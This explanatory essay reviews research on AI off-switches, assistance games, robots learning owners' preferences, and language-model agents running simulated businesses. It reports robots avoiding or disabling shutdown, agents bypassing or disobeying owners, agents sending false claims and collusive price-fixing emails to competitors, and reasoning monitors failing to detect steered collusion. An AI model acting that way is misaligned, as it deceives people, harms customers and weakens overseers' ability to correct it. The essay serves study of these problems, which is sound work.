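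Designers could reward the robot for being switched off, but if the reward were too large, the robot would press the switch itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that earlier work on balancing the robot's incentives to disable the switch and to press it could at best make the robot indifferent between the two.

An assistance game changes the robot's goal instead. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell sets out three principles for such a robot. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. In the simplest version, one person and one robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, and revises these probabilities as it watches her.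 She knows it is watching, so she can choose her actions to teach it.

### What the owner's decision is worth

In an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, an assistant can book its owner an expensive hotel room. It doesn't know how much she would like the room and considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely. It can book at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her switch it off if she objects.

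| What the robot does | Calculation | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Books at once | (−40 + 60) ÷ 2 | 10 |
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Lets the owner decide | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 | 18 |

There is a 60 per cent chance that the owner would like the room. If she would, it is worth 30 points on average and she lets the booking go ahead. Otherwise she switches the robot off and loses nothing. Letting her decide is therefore worth 8 points more than booking at once, so a robot whose goal is to get her what she wants has a reason to leave the switch working.

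Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this gain as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action to the owner, π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. They prove that if she always chooses what is better for her, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. The proof uses the same reasoning as the standard proof in decision theory that free information can't make a decision worse on average.

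The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the room could be worth anything from −1 to 99, booking at once is worth 49 on average and letting the owner decide is worth 49.005. The model assumes that asking doesn't burden the owner, but a real owner has to read the message. If reading it reduces the value to her by more than 8 points in the original example, or more than 0.005 in this one, the robot books without asking, which is sensible when its confidence is justified.

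Designers can't avoid the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how well a robot would serve customers with varying tastes, given an imperfect signal of what each one wanted. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

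### Owners who make mistakes

The owner's decision is worth less to the robot if she sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, however much is at stake. Choosing correctly every time is worth 18 points and choosing wrongly every time is worth −8, so letting her decide is worth 18 − 26*e*.

| Owner's error rate | Value of letting her decide | Value of booking at once |
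|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 10 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 10 |
| 20% | 12.8 | 10 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 10 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 10 |

The robot lets her decide as long as she is wrong less than about 31 per cent of the time. If it were certain that the room was worth 10 points, it would bypass her at any error rate above zero, because she could only change a right decision into a wrong one.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the owner approve an action with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and a larger β means she makes more errors. With β at 10, she approves a room worth −5 about 38 per cent of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2 per cent. Letting her decide is then worth about 16.5 points. Some owners shouldn't have the final decision, and their example is a toddler travelling alone to preschool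 in a self-driving car. A big red off switch would be a mistake there, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler has little idea.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first sends the robot information about her preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate her utilities. When she is prone to error, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is still uncertain after this estimate. The paper therefore warns against building such robots on machine-learning models that give a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty.

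A robot can also learn what its owner wants from her ordinary orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that always obeys with one that uses its owner's orders to estimate what she wants and then acts on that estimate. They prove that if the robot's model of her is right, the best robot of the second kind does at least as well on average as the obedient one. The two do equally well only if the second robot also always obeys, which is the best policy only when the owner never errs.

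The robot can gain this advantage only by disobeying. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, it disobeyed more as it learned more, until it followed an order only when the order was the best available. Owners who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the robot, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted because their orders were less reliable evidence.

They recommend a simpler robot that errs towards obedience. It assumes the owner has whichever preferences would make her orders so far most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If any robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences would follow her first order, this one will too. Its behaviour stays the same even if its designers misjudge how error-prone she is.

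### A robot that is confident and wrong

These results assume that the robot has considered everything its owner might care about. Suppose it is choosing between two detergents and considers only price and cleaning power. The owner tells the robot to buy the more expensive, weaker one because the other gives her son a rash. The other detergent is better however she weighs price against cleaning power, so the robot concludes that she made a mistake and buys that one instead.

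Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models of the owner's preferences left out some of the features the owner cared about. These robots obeyed less often than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than the always-obedient robot. Designers are therefore safer including too many features than too few.

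A robot can also test its own model of what its owners want. In Milli and colleagues' version, it obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its estimate from each order alone would have led it to obey that order. An adequate model should nearly always pass this check. If the model often fails, it is probably missing a feature, so the robot goes on obeying. In simulation, the check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

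*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault this test would miss. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.) Suppose the robot's software records a cool wash and a hot wash as the same action, "wash". The owner always orders a cool wash. The robot predicts "wash" each time, so it passes the test with a perfect score, but it then washes her jumpers at 90 degrees.

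Carey's main example is a robot whose reward function contains a programming error. The household version below uses his numbers, but the floors and cleaners are invented. A strong cleaner is worth 2 points on tiles and −50 on marble, while a mild one is worth 1 point on either. Half the floors are marble, and only the owner knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its software and counts ruined marble as +54.

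The faulty robot uses the strong cleaner whatever the owner orders, because it expects that cleaner to earn more than 1 point on either floor. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and the floor is marble, which takes 2.5 points off the average. No other case is worth more than 2 points, so the average is negative whatever the owner orders.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it. Once the faulty robot has picked up the strong cleaner, it expects to gain by continuing and to get nothing by stopping. It is uncertain about the floor, as an assistance game requires, but not about the part of its software that is wrong. If the designers program it to stop on command regardless of what it expects to gain, the owner can order the mild cleaner and press the switch if the robot picks up the strong one. She then gets 1 point from each sound robot and 0 from each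 faulty one, an average of 0.9.

This works only if the robot can't avoid the switch. If the faulty robot can reach the floor by a route where nobody can stop it, it takes that route. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a reward large enough to control the faulty robots also makes the working ones shut down, so the floor stays dirty. He also considers making the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would have expected from continuing. The robot then accepts the switch if avoiding it would slightly lower its reward, but avoids the switch if that brings any small benefit, such as spare parts from the dismantled switch.

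Carey chose his numbers to show that such a failure is possible, so they don't indicate how common it would be. His practical conclusion doesn't depend on them. An off switch is most useful when something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't rely on the rest of the software being right. He recommends a small, separate module that can override the robot and is simple enough to verify. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't construct one.

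This requires more of a robot than the off-switch game does, and researchers disagree about how much to require. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares two well-known definitions. Soares and colleagues want agents that let their programmers alter them or turn them off, don't deceive them, tend to repair broken safety measures and keep themselves correctable as they develop. Elliott Thornley's narrower definition requires agents to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue their goals competently. The robot in the hotel example is guaranteed to leave its switch working only while it is unsure about the room and trusts its owner's judgement.

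*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches by treating shutdown as a special case of an assistance game. In its model, each act available to the robot includes a decision to shut down or stay on, and the robot learns the person's command to shut down along with her preferences.

### When the owner and the robot know different things

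In the hotel example, the owner knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the robot and the owner each know something the other doesn't, the robot may have a reason to bypass even an owner who never makes mistakes.

In their example, an assistant has obtained some code to delete files from its owner's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

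| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, an owner with version 1.0 refuses because the code is worth −1 to her on average, while an owner with version 2.0 agrees because it is worth 2. The average over all four cases is 1 point. The assistant can raise this to 7/4 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Owners give the same replies as before when asked, but an owner with version 1.0 now gets the 3 points from legacy code that she would have turned down. In this example, the owner never loses points when the assistant acts without asking, but she can no longer refuse legacy code.

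The obvious solution is for the assistant to tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if either party can share everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. Partial remedies are less reliable, and in some of their examples the robot defers less often when the owner knows more, when the robot knows less, or when the two can exchange a limited amount of information. They assume a single decision and no penalty for seeking advice, so the results may differ for a robot that lives with its owner for years.

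A robot may also be unable to learn enough by watching its owner. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a person's action is a best choice for either of two goals, a robot that observes it may be unable to tell for certain which goal she has. In an invented example, an owner who wants coffee always starts by filling the kettle, while one who wants tea is equally likely to fill the kettle or fetch the teapot. If coffee and tea were equally likely beforehand, seeing her fill the kettle raises the probability of coffee to only two thirds, even if the robot assumes she never errs. An owner who knows the robot is watching can remove the ambiguity by always fetching the teapot first when she wants tea.

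The owner's preferences may also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows them to differ from one round to the next, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. It proves fundamental limits to learning when the preferences can adapt during play. This matters in a home, where the robot's behaviour may change what people want. Russell warns that a machine must not have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Otherwise, a robot that makes bad coffee could succeed by serving it until its owner stops minding.

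### A second owner

An assistance game with one owner still produces a loyal robot like the one that delayed the secretary-general's plane. If Alice and Bob share a robot, it has to weigh their preferences against each other even if it ignores the neighbours. Suppose it has a free afternoon. Alice values a whole afternoon of its help at 30 points, half an afternoon at 20 and none at 0, and Bob's values are the same.

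The economist John Harsanyi provided the standard answer. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would make one person better off without making another worse off. As Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, summarise Harsanyi's theorem, if the owners agree about how likely each plan is to lead to each outcome, a Pareto-optimal robot maximises

*w* × Alice's utility + (1 − *w*) × Bob's utility

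for some fixed weight *w* from 0 to 1. If *w* is above 2/3, the robot spends the whole afternoon with Alice. If it is below 1/3, the robot spends it all with Bob, and in between it divides the time equally.

A graph shows why a weighted sum is enough. Each plan is a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The robot can toss a coin to choose between two plans, so every point on the line between them is available too, and the set of points is convex. At any Pareto-optimal point, a straight line can therefore touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

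The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and equal weights mean little unless the two people's points are worth the same. Dividing all of Bob's numbers by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, because he still ranks every choice and every gamble as before. But half the afternoon is now worth 2 points to him, and the whole afternoon 3. With equal weights, splitting the time scores 20 + 2 = 22 and giving it all to Alice scores 30, so Bob gets nothing. His behaviour can't show which set of numbers is right, since he would act the same way with either.

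Designers could stipulate that each person's best outcome is worth 1 point and their worst 0, so that the robot can compare preferences between people. The robot would then count Alice's slight preference for music as much as Bob's wish for silence, even if Bob has a migraine. A person would judge from Bob's face that he has more at stake. A robot could learn to do the same, but it would be relying on an assumption about how faces relate to feelings.

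Russell lists comparing different people's preferences among the open problems for assistance games. Another is how to handle people's preferences about their position relative to others. If Alice wants her room to be tidier than Bob's, the robot can please her by neglecting his. Yang and colleagues' joint objective avoids comparing preferences by adding up bits of empowerment, but it does not account for what people want to do with their freedom.

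### A bet between the owners

Harsanyi's formula can fail when the owners disagree about the facts. In Critch and Russell's thought experiment, Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of a cake they will share. This version keeps the numbers but replaces the cake with the robot's afternoon and the colour with the weather. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 90 per cent, and Bob thinks it is 10 per cent. Each of them needs the robot as much in rain as in dry weather.

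If the robot divides the afternoon equally, each gets 20 points. If it instead works only for Alice when it rains and only for Bob when it stays dry, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, so both prefer this plan. Critch and Russell show that no fixed weight could give both of them an expected 27 points. A robot with a fixed weight on Alice has no reason to treat her differently because of the weather.

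They prove that when its owners' beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal robot must use each owner's own beliefs to judge how well a plan serves that owner. It must also multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given to what the robot has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice gives rain a 90 per cent chance, Bob gives it 10 per cent, and it rains. Their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which gives Alice 90 per cent of the total. That is above two thirds, so she gets the whole afternoon. If each repeats their forecast for the next day and it stays dry, the weights become equal again. When the owners share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

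Critch and Russell think such a policy could make people more willing to share a machine. Members of a family might share a team of robots instead of each buying their own. Two countries might share a powerful AI system rather than race to build their own. Critch says the danger of such a race is his main reason for the work.

The plan is attractive only because Alice and Bob each expect to win the bet. Whatever the true chance of rain, at least one of them will average 15 points or less, whereas dividing the afternoon would guarantee each of them 20. A robot with a good weather forecast would know who was going to lose, but the theorem requires it to use Bob's own forecast to judge what is good for him. Critch and Russell assume that each owner knows what the other believes and still disagrees. People who took each other's views seriously might well revise their forecasts and divide the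 afternoon instead.

The shift in priority can also become extreme. If Bob makes the same forecast for three days and it rains on all of them, his weight falls to about 0.1 per cent. He still needs as much help, but he gets almost none because he is bad at predicting the weather. Critch and Russell acknowledge that a policy like this works only if the owners are still willing to honour it after the bets are settled, and Bob could unplug the robot.

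### Owners who exaggerate

A robot that learns from two owners also gives each of them a reason to mislead it. Suppose Alice likes the living room at 20 degrees and Bob likes it at 24. The robot looks at the temperature each chooses for their own bedroom and sets the living room to the average, 22. If Bob sets his bedroom to 28, the robot sets the living room to 24, as he wants. If Alice responds by setting hers to 16, the living room returns to 22, and both of them sleep badly without gaining anything.

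Preventing misreporting is hard in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved limits on voting systems in which nobody can gain by misreporting, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) applies those limits to robots that learn from demonstrations. When people care little about what happens while they are demonstrating, the only methods that always remove the incentive to misreport are those that allow just two possible outcomes, those that let a single person choose from a set of options, and random mixtures of such methods. The robot could toss a coin and let the winner set the thermostat, but Alice and Bob would then get 20 or 24 degrees and never the compromise of 22.

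Gibbard's result covers a wide range of possible preferences, and some household disputes are simpler. If three people each want the room as close as possible to their own favourite temperature, the robot can choose the middle one of the three. Nobody can gain by exaggerating. Whoever wants the warmest room is already above the middle, so asking for more heat changes nothing. This works because temperatures lie along a line, but cooking, cleaning and walking the dog have no such order.

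In a second paper called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) find another way to avoid the result in games they call "collegial". In these games, people obtain enough of their total reward through their own actions that they show their preferences honestly as they work, because pretending would lose them too much reward.

The thermostat example shows how long the robot must watch to keep Bob honest. Suppose Bob loses one point a day for every degree by which a room differs from his favourite temperature. The robot watches the bedrooms for *n* days and then controls the living room for *m* days. For every degree that Bob exaggerates, he loses *n* points in his bedroom and gains at most *m*/2 points in the living room. He therefore does best by being honest, whatever Alice does, as long as *n* is at least *m*/2. For example, if the robot will control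 the living room for 30 days, it has to watch the bedrooms for at least 15.

This is a substantial drawback, because a household robot is useful to the extent that it saves people from doing things themselves. If the robot watches its owners for a fortnight and then runs the house for ten years, they have plenty of reason to exaggerate their preferences during that fortnight. In practice, a family may do better than the model predicts, since Alice knows that Bob doesn't like sleeping at 28 degrees.

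### Norms for a role in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine should aim to follow norms suited to its role, rather than to satisfy preferences. The people it affects should agree on these norms. A machine that does one task for one person should meet the standards for that task, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. On this view, preferences are evidence about the standards. When people rate a chatbot's answers for harmlessness, for example, their ratings help show what counts as harmless, and training the chatbot on them doesn't align it with any one person's preferences.

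A household robot designed this way would stop when its owner told it to, even if it was certain she was mistaken, because stopping on request is part of its job. This would answer Wright's objection that a preference-satisfying machine gives a patient's refusal no authority. The design could also settle some disputes between owners without comparing their utilities. If the household agreed that Alice and Bob would have the robot on alternate afternoons, neither could get more of its time by exaggerating how much they wanted it. Neighbours could also have a say, for instance about when the robot may vacuum.

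Supporters of assistance games can reasonably reply that a robot can't do most jobs well without learning preferences. For example, the norms for making coffee include making it the way the drinker likes it. This shows that preferences matter within a role, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept because they object to making preferences the ultimate target.

A harder question is how people would reach an agreement. They would negotiate based on what they want, and Bob could exaggerate to Alice as easily as to the robot. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as affected and how much each person's objection matters, which brings back the problem of choosing weights. But Alice and Bob would argue about the weights openly and could change them later, whereas a robot that maximises a weighted sum has them built in. An agreement could still be unfair, for example if a tenant accepts a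 landlord's rules about a shared robot because she can't afford to move.

Carey's argument also applies to norms, since designers can program them incorrectly. If the norm is to stop whenever anyone presses the switch, the toddler on the way to preschool can strand the car on a motorway. If the norm makes an exception for small children, the car has to recognise them, and it may confidently mistake a short adult for a child and keep driving when she presses the switch.

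## Business agents told to make a profit

A company that puts an agent in charge of a business can tell it simply to make a profit, an objective that leaves out customers, suppliers and competitors. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines the emails such agents send each other in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which language models run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. About one email in eight contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude, although the agents' instructions included nothing about how to behave.

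The simulation grew out of a test for a single agent. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave a model $500, charged it $2 a day, and had it order stock, set prices and keep one vending machine filled. It tested whether models could stay coherent over a long task, and often they couldn't. In one run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. A confused agent like this can make false statements without meaning to deceive anyone, which makes the later simulation harder to interpret.

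### A year of emails between competitors

The Arena usually has four agents, which run machines at the same location and compete for customers. The simulator scores each agent on its own profit and removes any agent that fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Agents can see each other's prices and stock, send each other money or goods, and exchange private emails. Li and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models.

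In one email, an agent run by Claude Opus 4.6 tells a competitor run by Gemini 3 Pro that several operators have been discussing prices "to keep margins healthy for everyone". The agent suggests charging $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, and offers to share supplier contacts. Customers would pay for those margins, but the agent's objective doesn't include their interests.

Li and colleagues classified the emails in three steps:

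- A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted each email into one of 12 types without being told which models had written and received it.
- The same model listed the factual claims in each email, and ordinary software checked them against the simulator's records. A materially false claim was enough to make an email count as misaligned.
- The model then read a summary of the sender's reasoning, looking for signs that the sender meant to mislead.

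An email counts as misaligned based on its content, whether or not anyone acts on it. Agents may raise or match prices on their own initiative, or pool orders to meet a supplier's minimum, without being counted as misaligned.

By this standard, 12.6 per cent of the emails were misaligned (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 16.6). All 20 runs contained some, and 59 of the 79 agents sent at least one. About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails contained false claims and about 21 per cent involved collusion. Even without the false claims, 17 of the 20 runs contained misaligned emails.

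When models from two other companies replaced Claude as the judge, the rates were 11.5 and 10.4 per cent. One of the researchers also labelled 50 emails by hand. The published accuracy figures imply that the judge in the first step caught only four of the seven emails the researcher considered misaligned and wrongly flagged one of the other 43, so the true rate may be higher. But the same researcher had written the classification rules, so this comparison tests whether the judge applies the rules correctly, not whether the rules are good.

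### Dishonest or confused?

Agents that count only their own profit would be expected to propose fixing prices, but their false claims are harder to explain. Most of these claimed that something had already happened, with 137 about payments and 70 about deliveries of goods to another agent. An agent could check a payment in its bank record, and in 73 per cent of the false payment claims it had looked at that record within the previous simulated day. No tool could confirm a past delivery, so the agent had to rely on its memory and notes.

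Li and colleagues found little evidence in the reasoning summaries that the agents were lying. Of the 131 emails with false claims and available reasoning, none showed a clear intention to deceive. Across all types of misaligned email, 33 out of 218 did, mostly involving collusion. But the reasoning behind another 69 emails, which had passed the first two steps, showed that the sender knew it was misrepresenting something. These are minimum figures, because a summary may omit part of the reasoning.

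The researchers also checked whether agents kept their promises to send money or goods. Agents kept 57 per cent of the promises made in misaligned emails and 32 per cent of those in neutral ones. The researchers conclude that the false claims do not come from an inability to act on commitments. That is reasonable, but an agent that keeps its promises could still make false claims because it has a poor memory of what it has already sent.

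Agents that perceived and planned perfectly would probably still try to fix prices, because doing so can raise profits. Many of the false payment claims, though, might disappear if the agents kept better records. The 12.6 per cent figure therefore combines harm caused by the objective with ordinary mistakes, in unknown proportions. Every agent was also told to run its business profitably, so the study can't show how many such emails the agents would have sent with a different objective.

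### What made misaligned emails more likely

An agent's odds of sending a competitor a misaligned email rose by a factor of 1.65 if at least one of the last five emails from that competitor was misaligned, and by a factor of 1.58 when the agent's stock was low. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so either factor alone would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 15 per cent.

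The first association is better supported. It held with several statistical methods, including one that compared each agent with its own usual behaviour. The association with low stock was weaker when the other two models were the judges, and could then have been due to chance. Li and colleagues do not claim that either association is causal. For example, two agents might exchange false claims because each has lost track of the same delivery, rather than because one is retaliating.

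The odds of an email being misaligned fell by about a tenth every 30 days. The researchers had expected misaligned emails to become more common during the year, as agents lost coherence or saw the end approaching. They found no clear effect of falling revenue, but they had the necessary data for only 196 emails.

More capable models did not behave better or worse. The rate of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent across models, but it had almost no correlation with how much profit a model made when running a business alone (−0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1). Stronger models also did not single out weaker ones. These comparisons cover only 12 models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

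All of this happened in a simulation with no human customers or competitors. Andon Labs, which maintains the Arena, does not release it publicly, so other researchers have to ask for access to check the results. Petersson, who worked on both vending studies, co-founded the company.

### Told to avoid collusion

The most obvious remedy is to add a rule about conduct to the instructions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested this in a simpler simulation, in which two agents repeatedly set prices for competing firms and can't send each other messages. Each item costs a firm $1 to supply. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells

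100 × exp(8 − 4*p*₁) ÷ [exp(8 − 4*p*₁) + exp(8 − 4*p*₂) + 1]

items per round, and the second firm's sales follow the same pattern. A firm that cuts its price takes some customers from its rival and attracts some who would otherwise have bought nothing. If each firm considers only its own profit in the current round, they end up charging about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.93. The table gives each firm's profit at these two prices, with the first firm's profit listed first.

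| | Second charges $1.47 | Second charges $1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| First charges $1.47 | 22.3, 22.3 | 36.8, 11.8 |
| First charges $1.93 | 11.8, 36.8 | 33.8, 33.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by undercutting the other but both would do better if neither did. Unlike in the usual story, customers lose when the two firms cooperate. Keeping prices high without an agreement is called tacit collusion, and it is largely legal.

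The agents used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They started near the competitive price and played 300 rounds. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each set of instructions and measured collusion by "profit gain", which is 0 if the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist.

| Instruction | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
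| Maximise profit, with a warning that behaviour is monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and collude | $1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |

Agents told only to maximise profit charged more than the competitive price. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid collusion, the average price rose by another 23 cents and each firm's profit fell from 27.4 to 24.4 per round. The confidence intervals for the two prices overlap slightly, so the increase could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped customers.

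The paper's explanation is that the extra text made this small model price less rationally. It also reports that GPT-5.4, a more advanced model, responded better to the same kind of instruction. The experiment therefore shows only that such an instruction can't be assumed to work.

It also shows that profit gain can be a misleading measure of collusion. Profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.19, which looks like an improvement if you don't check the price. If both firms charged $2.35, customers would pay 60 per cent more than at the competitive price of $1.47, but each firm would earn 22.3 at either price, so profit gain would be zero.

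A more effective method was to identify patterns in the model's internal activity that had preceded higher or lower levels of collusion, then add or subtract them while the model was running. Steering the model towards competition lowered the price to $1.49, while steering it towards collusion raised profit gain to 0.78. Yet a model that read the agents' written reasoning rated the likelihood of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent in every case, and a panel of seven models did no better at detecting the change. This is also a reason for caution about the vending study, whose third step relied on summaries of agents' reasoning.

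*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* concludes that agents should have to pass tests of their actual pricing before firms may use them in real markets. To pass, an agent would have to keep prices near the competitive level as well as make no excess profit, which deals with the $2.35 case. The paper acknowledges that an agent might recognise the test and behave differently afterwards. Critics can also object that real markets have more firms and less predictable demand than this game. The paper points out that real markets also have features that help firms to coordinate, such as the same competitors meeting year after year. A game with two firms and a fixed demand formula can't show which of these differences matter more.

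### When competition bankrupts everyone

Agents pursuing profit can also set prices too low. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms selling the same product for 365 days. When each customer compared three firms, 87 per cent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67 per cent of those run by GPT 5.4. These firms had undercut each other until they were selling below cost. The surviving Gemini firms then charged more than three times what the product cost them. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt.

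The results probably differ from those of the two-firm pricing game partly because customers behave differently. In Agent Bazaar, each customer buys from the cheapest firm they see, so undercutting a rival by a cent can win every customer who sees both firms, while a small price cut in the pricing game wins only a few customers.

Karten and colleagues tried telling some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their competitors did. With Gemini, this reduced bankruptcies to 7 per cent, but only when all five firms had the instruction. Even with the instruction, at least 65 per cent of firms went bankrupt when customers could compare all five, whichever model ran them. The researchers then trained a fairly small model on the simulated markets, and it outscored all the larger models they tested.

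Karten and colleagues' score averages four measures: stability, resistance to fraud, the survival of the market and the agents' profit. None of these falls just because customers pay high prices, so a stable cartel could score well. They intend their goal, "economic alignment", to include people's welfare, but a designer who used this score as an objective would again leave out part of what customers care about.

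### What if both did this?

Training can change the objective itself instead of adding a rule to it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained language models to follow two utility functions from economics. The first, *homo economicus*, counts only the agent's own payoff. The second, *homo moralis*, comes from the economists Alger and Weibull and draws on Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Its utility is

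(1 − κ) × own payoff, given what the other does + κ × own payoff if both acted alike

The weight κ (kappa) runs from 0 for a purely selfish agent towards 1 for an agent that considers only what would happen if both did the same.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The *homo moralis* utilities are:

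| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3κ |
| Defect | 5 − 4κ | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting is worth (1 − κ) × 5 + κ × 1 = 5 − 4κ, so cooperating is better when κ is above 1/2. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth (1 − κ) × 0 + κ × 3 = 3κ, so cooperating is better when κ is above 1/3.

An agent with κ between these values defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. At κ = 0.4, defecting against a cooperator scores 3.4 rather than 3, and cooperating with a defector scores 1.2 rather than 1. Most people do the reverse when they return favours and punish cheats. The formula doesn't account for what the other player deserves, and in this game a player gives up 2 points by cooperating with a cooperator but only 1 by cooperating with a defector.

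### Four hundred worked examples

Lu and colleagues first tested GPT-4o without extra training. It cooperated in nearly every game and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. Instructions describing it as self-interested or partly moral did not make it behave consistently in either way.

They then trained one copy of GPT-4o on each utility function, setting κ to 0.5 for the moral one. Each copy learned from 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The agent has an equal chance of playing either role, so it needs a plan for both. Each example gave the payoffs, the reasoning and the best plan, assuming other players cooperate about as often as people did in an earlier experiment.

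In one example, both players get 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 34. A selfish agent should cooperate when it moves first, because enough people cooperate in return that it earns 47.2 on average, against 43.7 for defecting. When it moves second, it should always defect, since 90 is more than 81. If both players followed this plan, they would average only 62. A *homo moralis* agent with κ at 0.5 would cooperate first and return cooperation, because each player would get 81 if both did that.

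The table shows how often people and models cooperated in six games of this type.

| | People | GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained to be moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| After the other cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| After the other defected | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |

The selfish training clearly worked on second moves but less well on first moves, where the model always cooperated, even when its stated beliefs about the other player made defection the better choice. Lu and colleagues suggest that it was trained on too many examples in which cooperating first was right.

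The moral model cooperated about as often as untrained GPT-4o, so its response to the payoffs is better evidence of the training's effect than its averages are. In one game, mutual cooperation gave each player only 45, while a lone defector got 90 and the other player 10. The moral model returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time in this game. That fits the formula, because two players who each cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second would average 50, more than they would get by always cooperating. Lu and colleagues estimated κ from the models' choices across all the games, and got 0.41 for the moral model, 0.17 for the selfish one and 0.05 for untrained GPT-4o. Training moved the moral model most of the way to its target of 0.5, but moved the selfish one further from its target of 0.

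### From games to cars and prices

To see whether the training carried over to other decisions, Lu and colleagues gave the models two of the driverless-car surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues had given to people. All the models answered that it was moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. Their answers differed more when they were asked to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a car programmed to save the most lives. The selfish model averaged 20 for an imagined trip with a relative and 87.5 for one with a colleague, while the moral model averaged 66 and 67.

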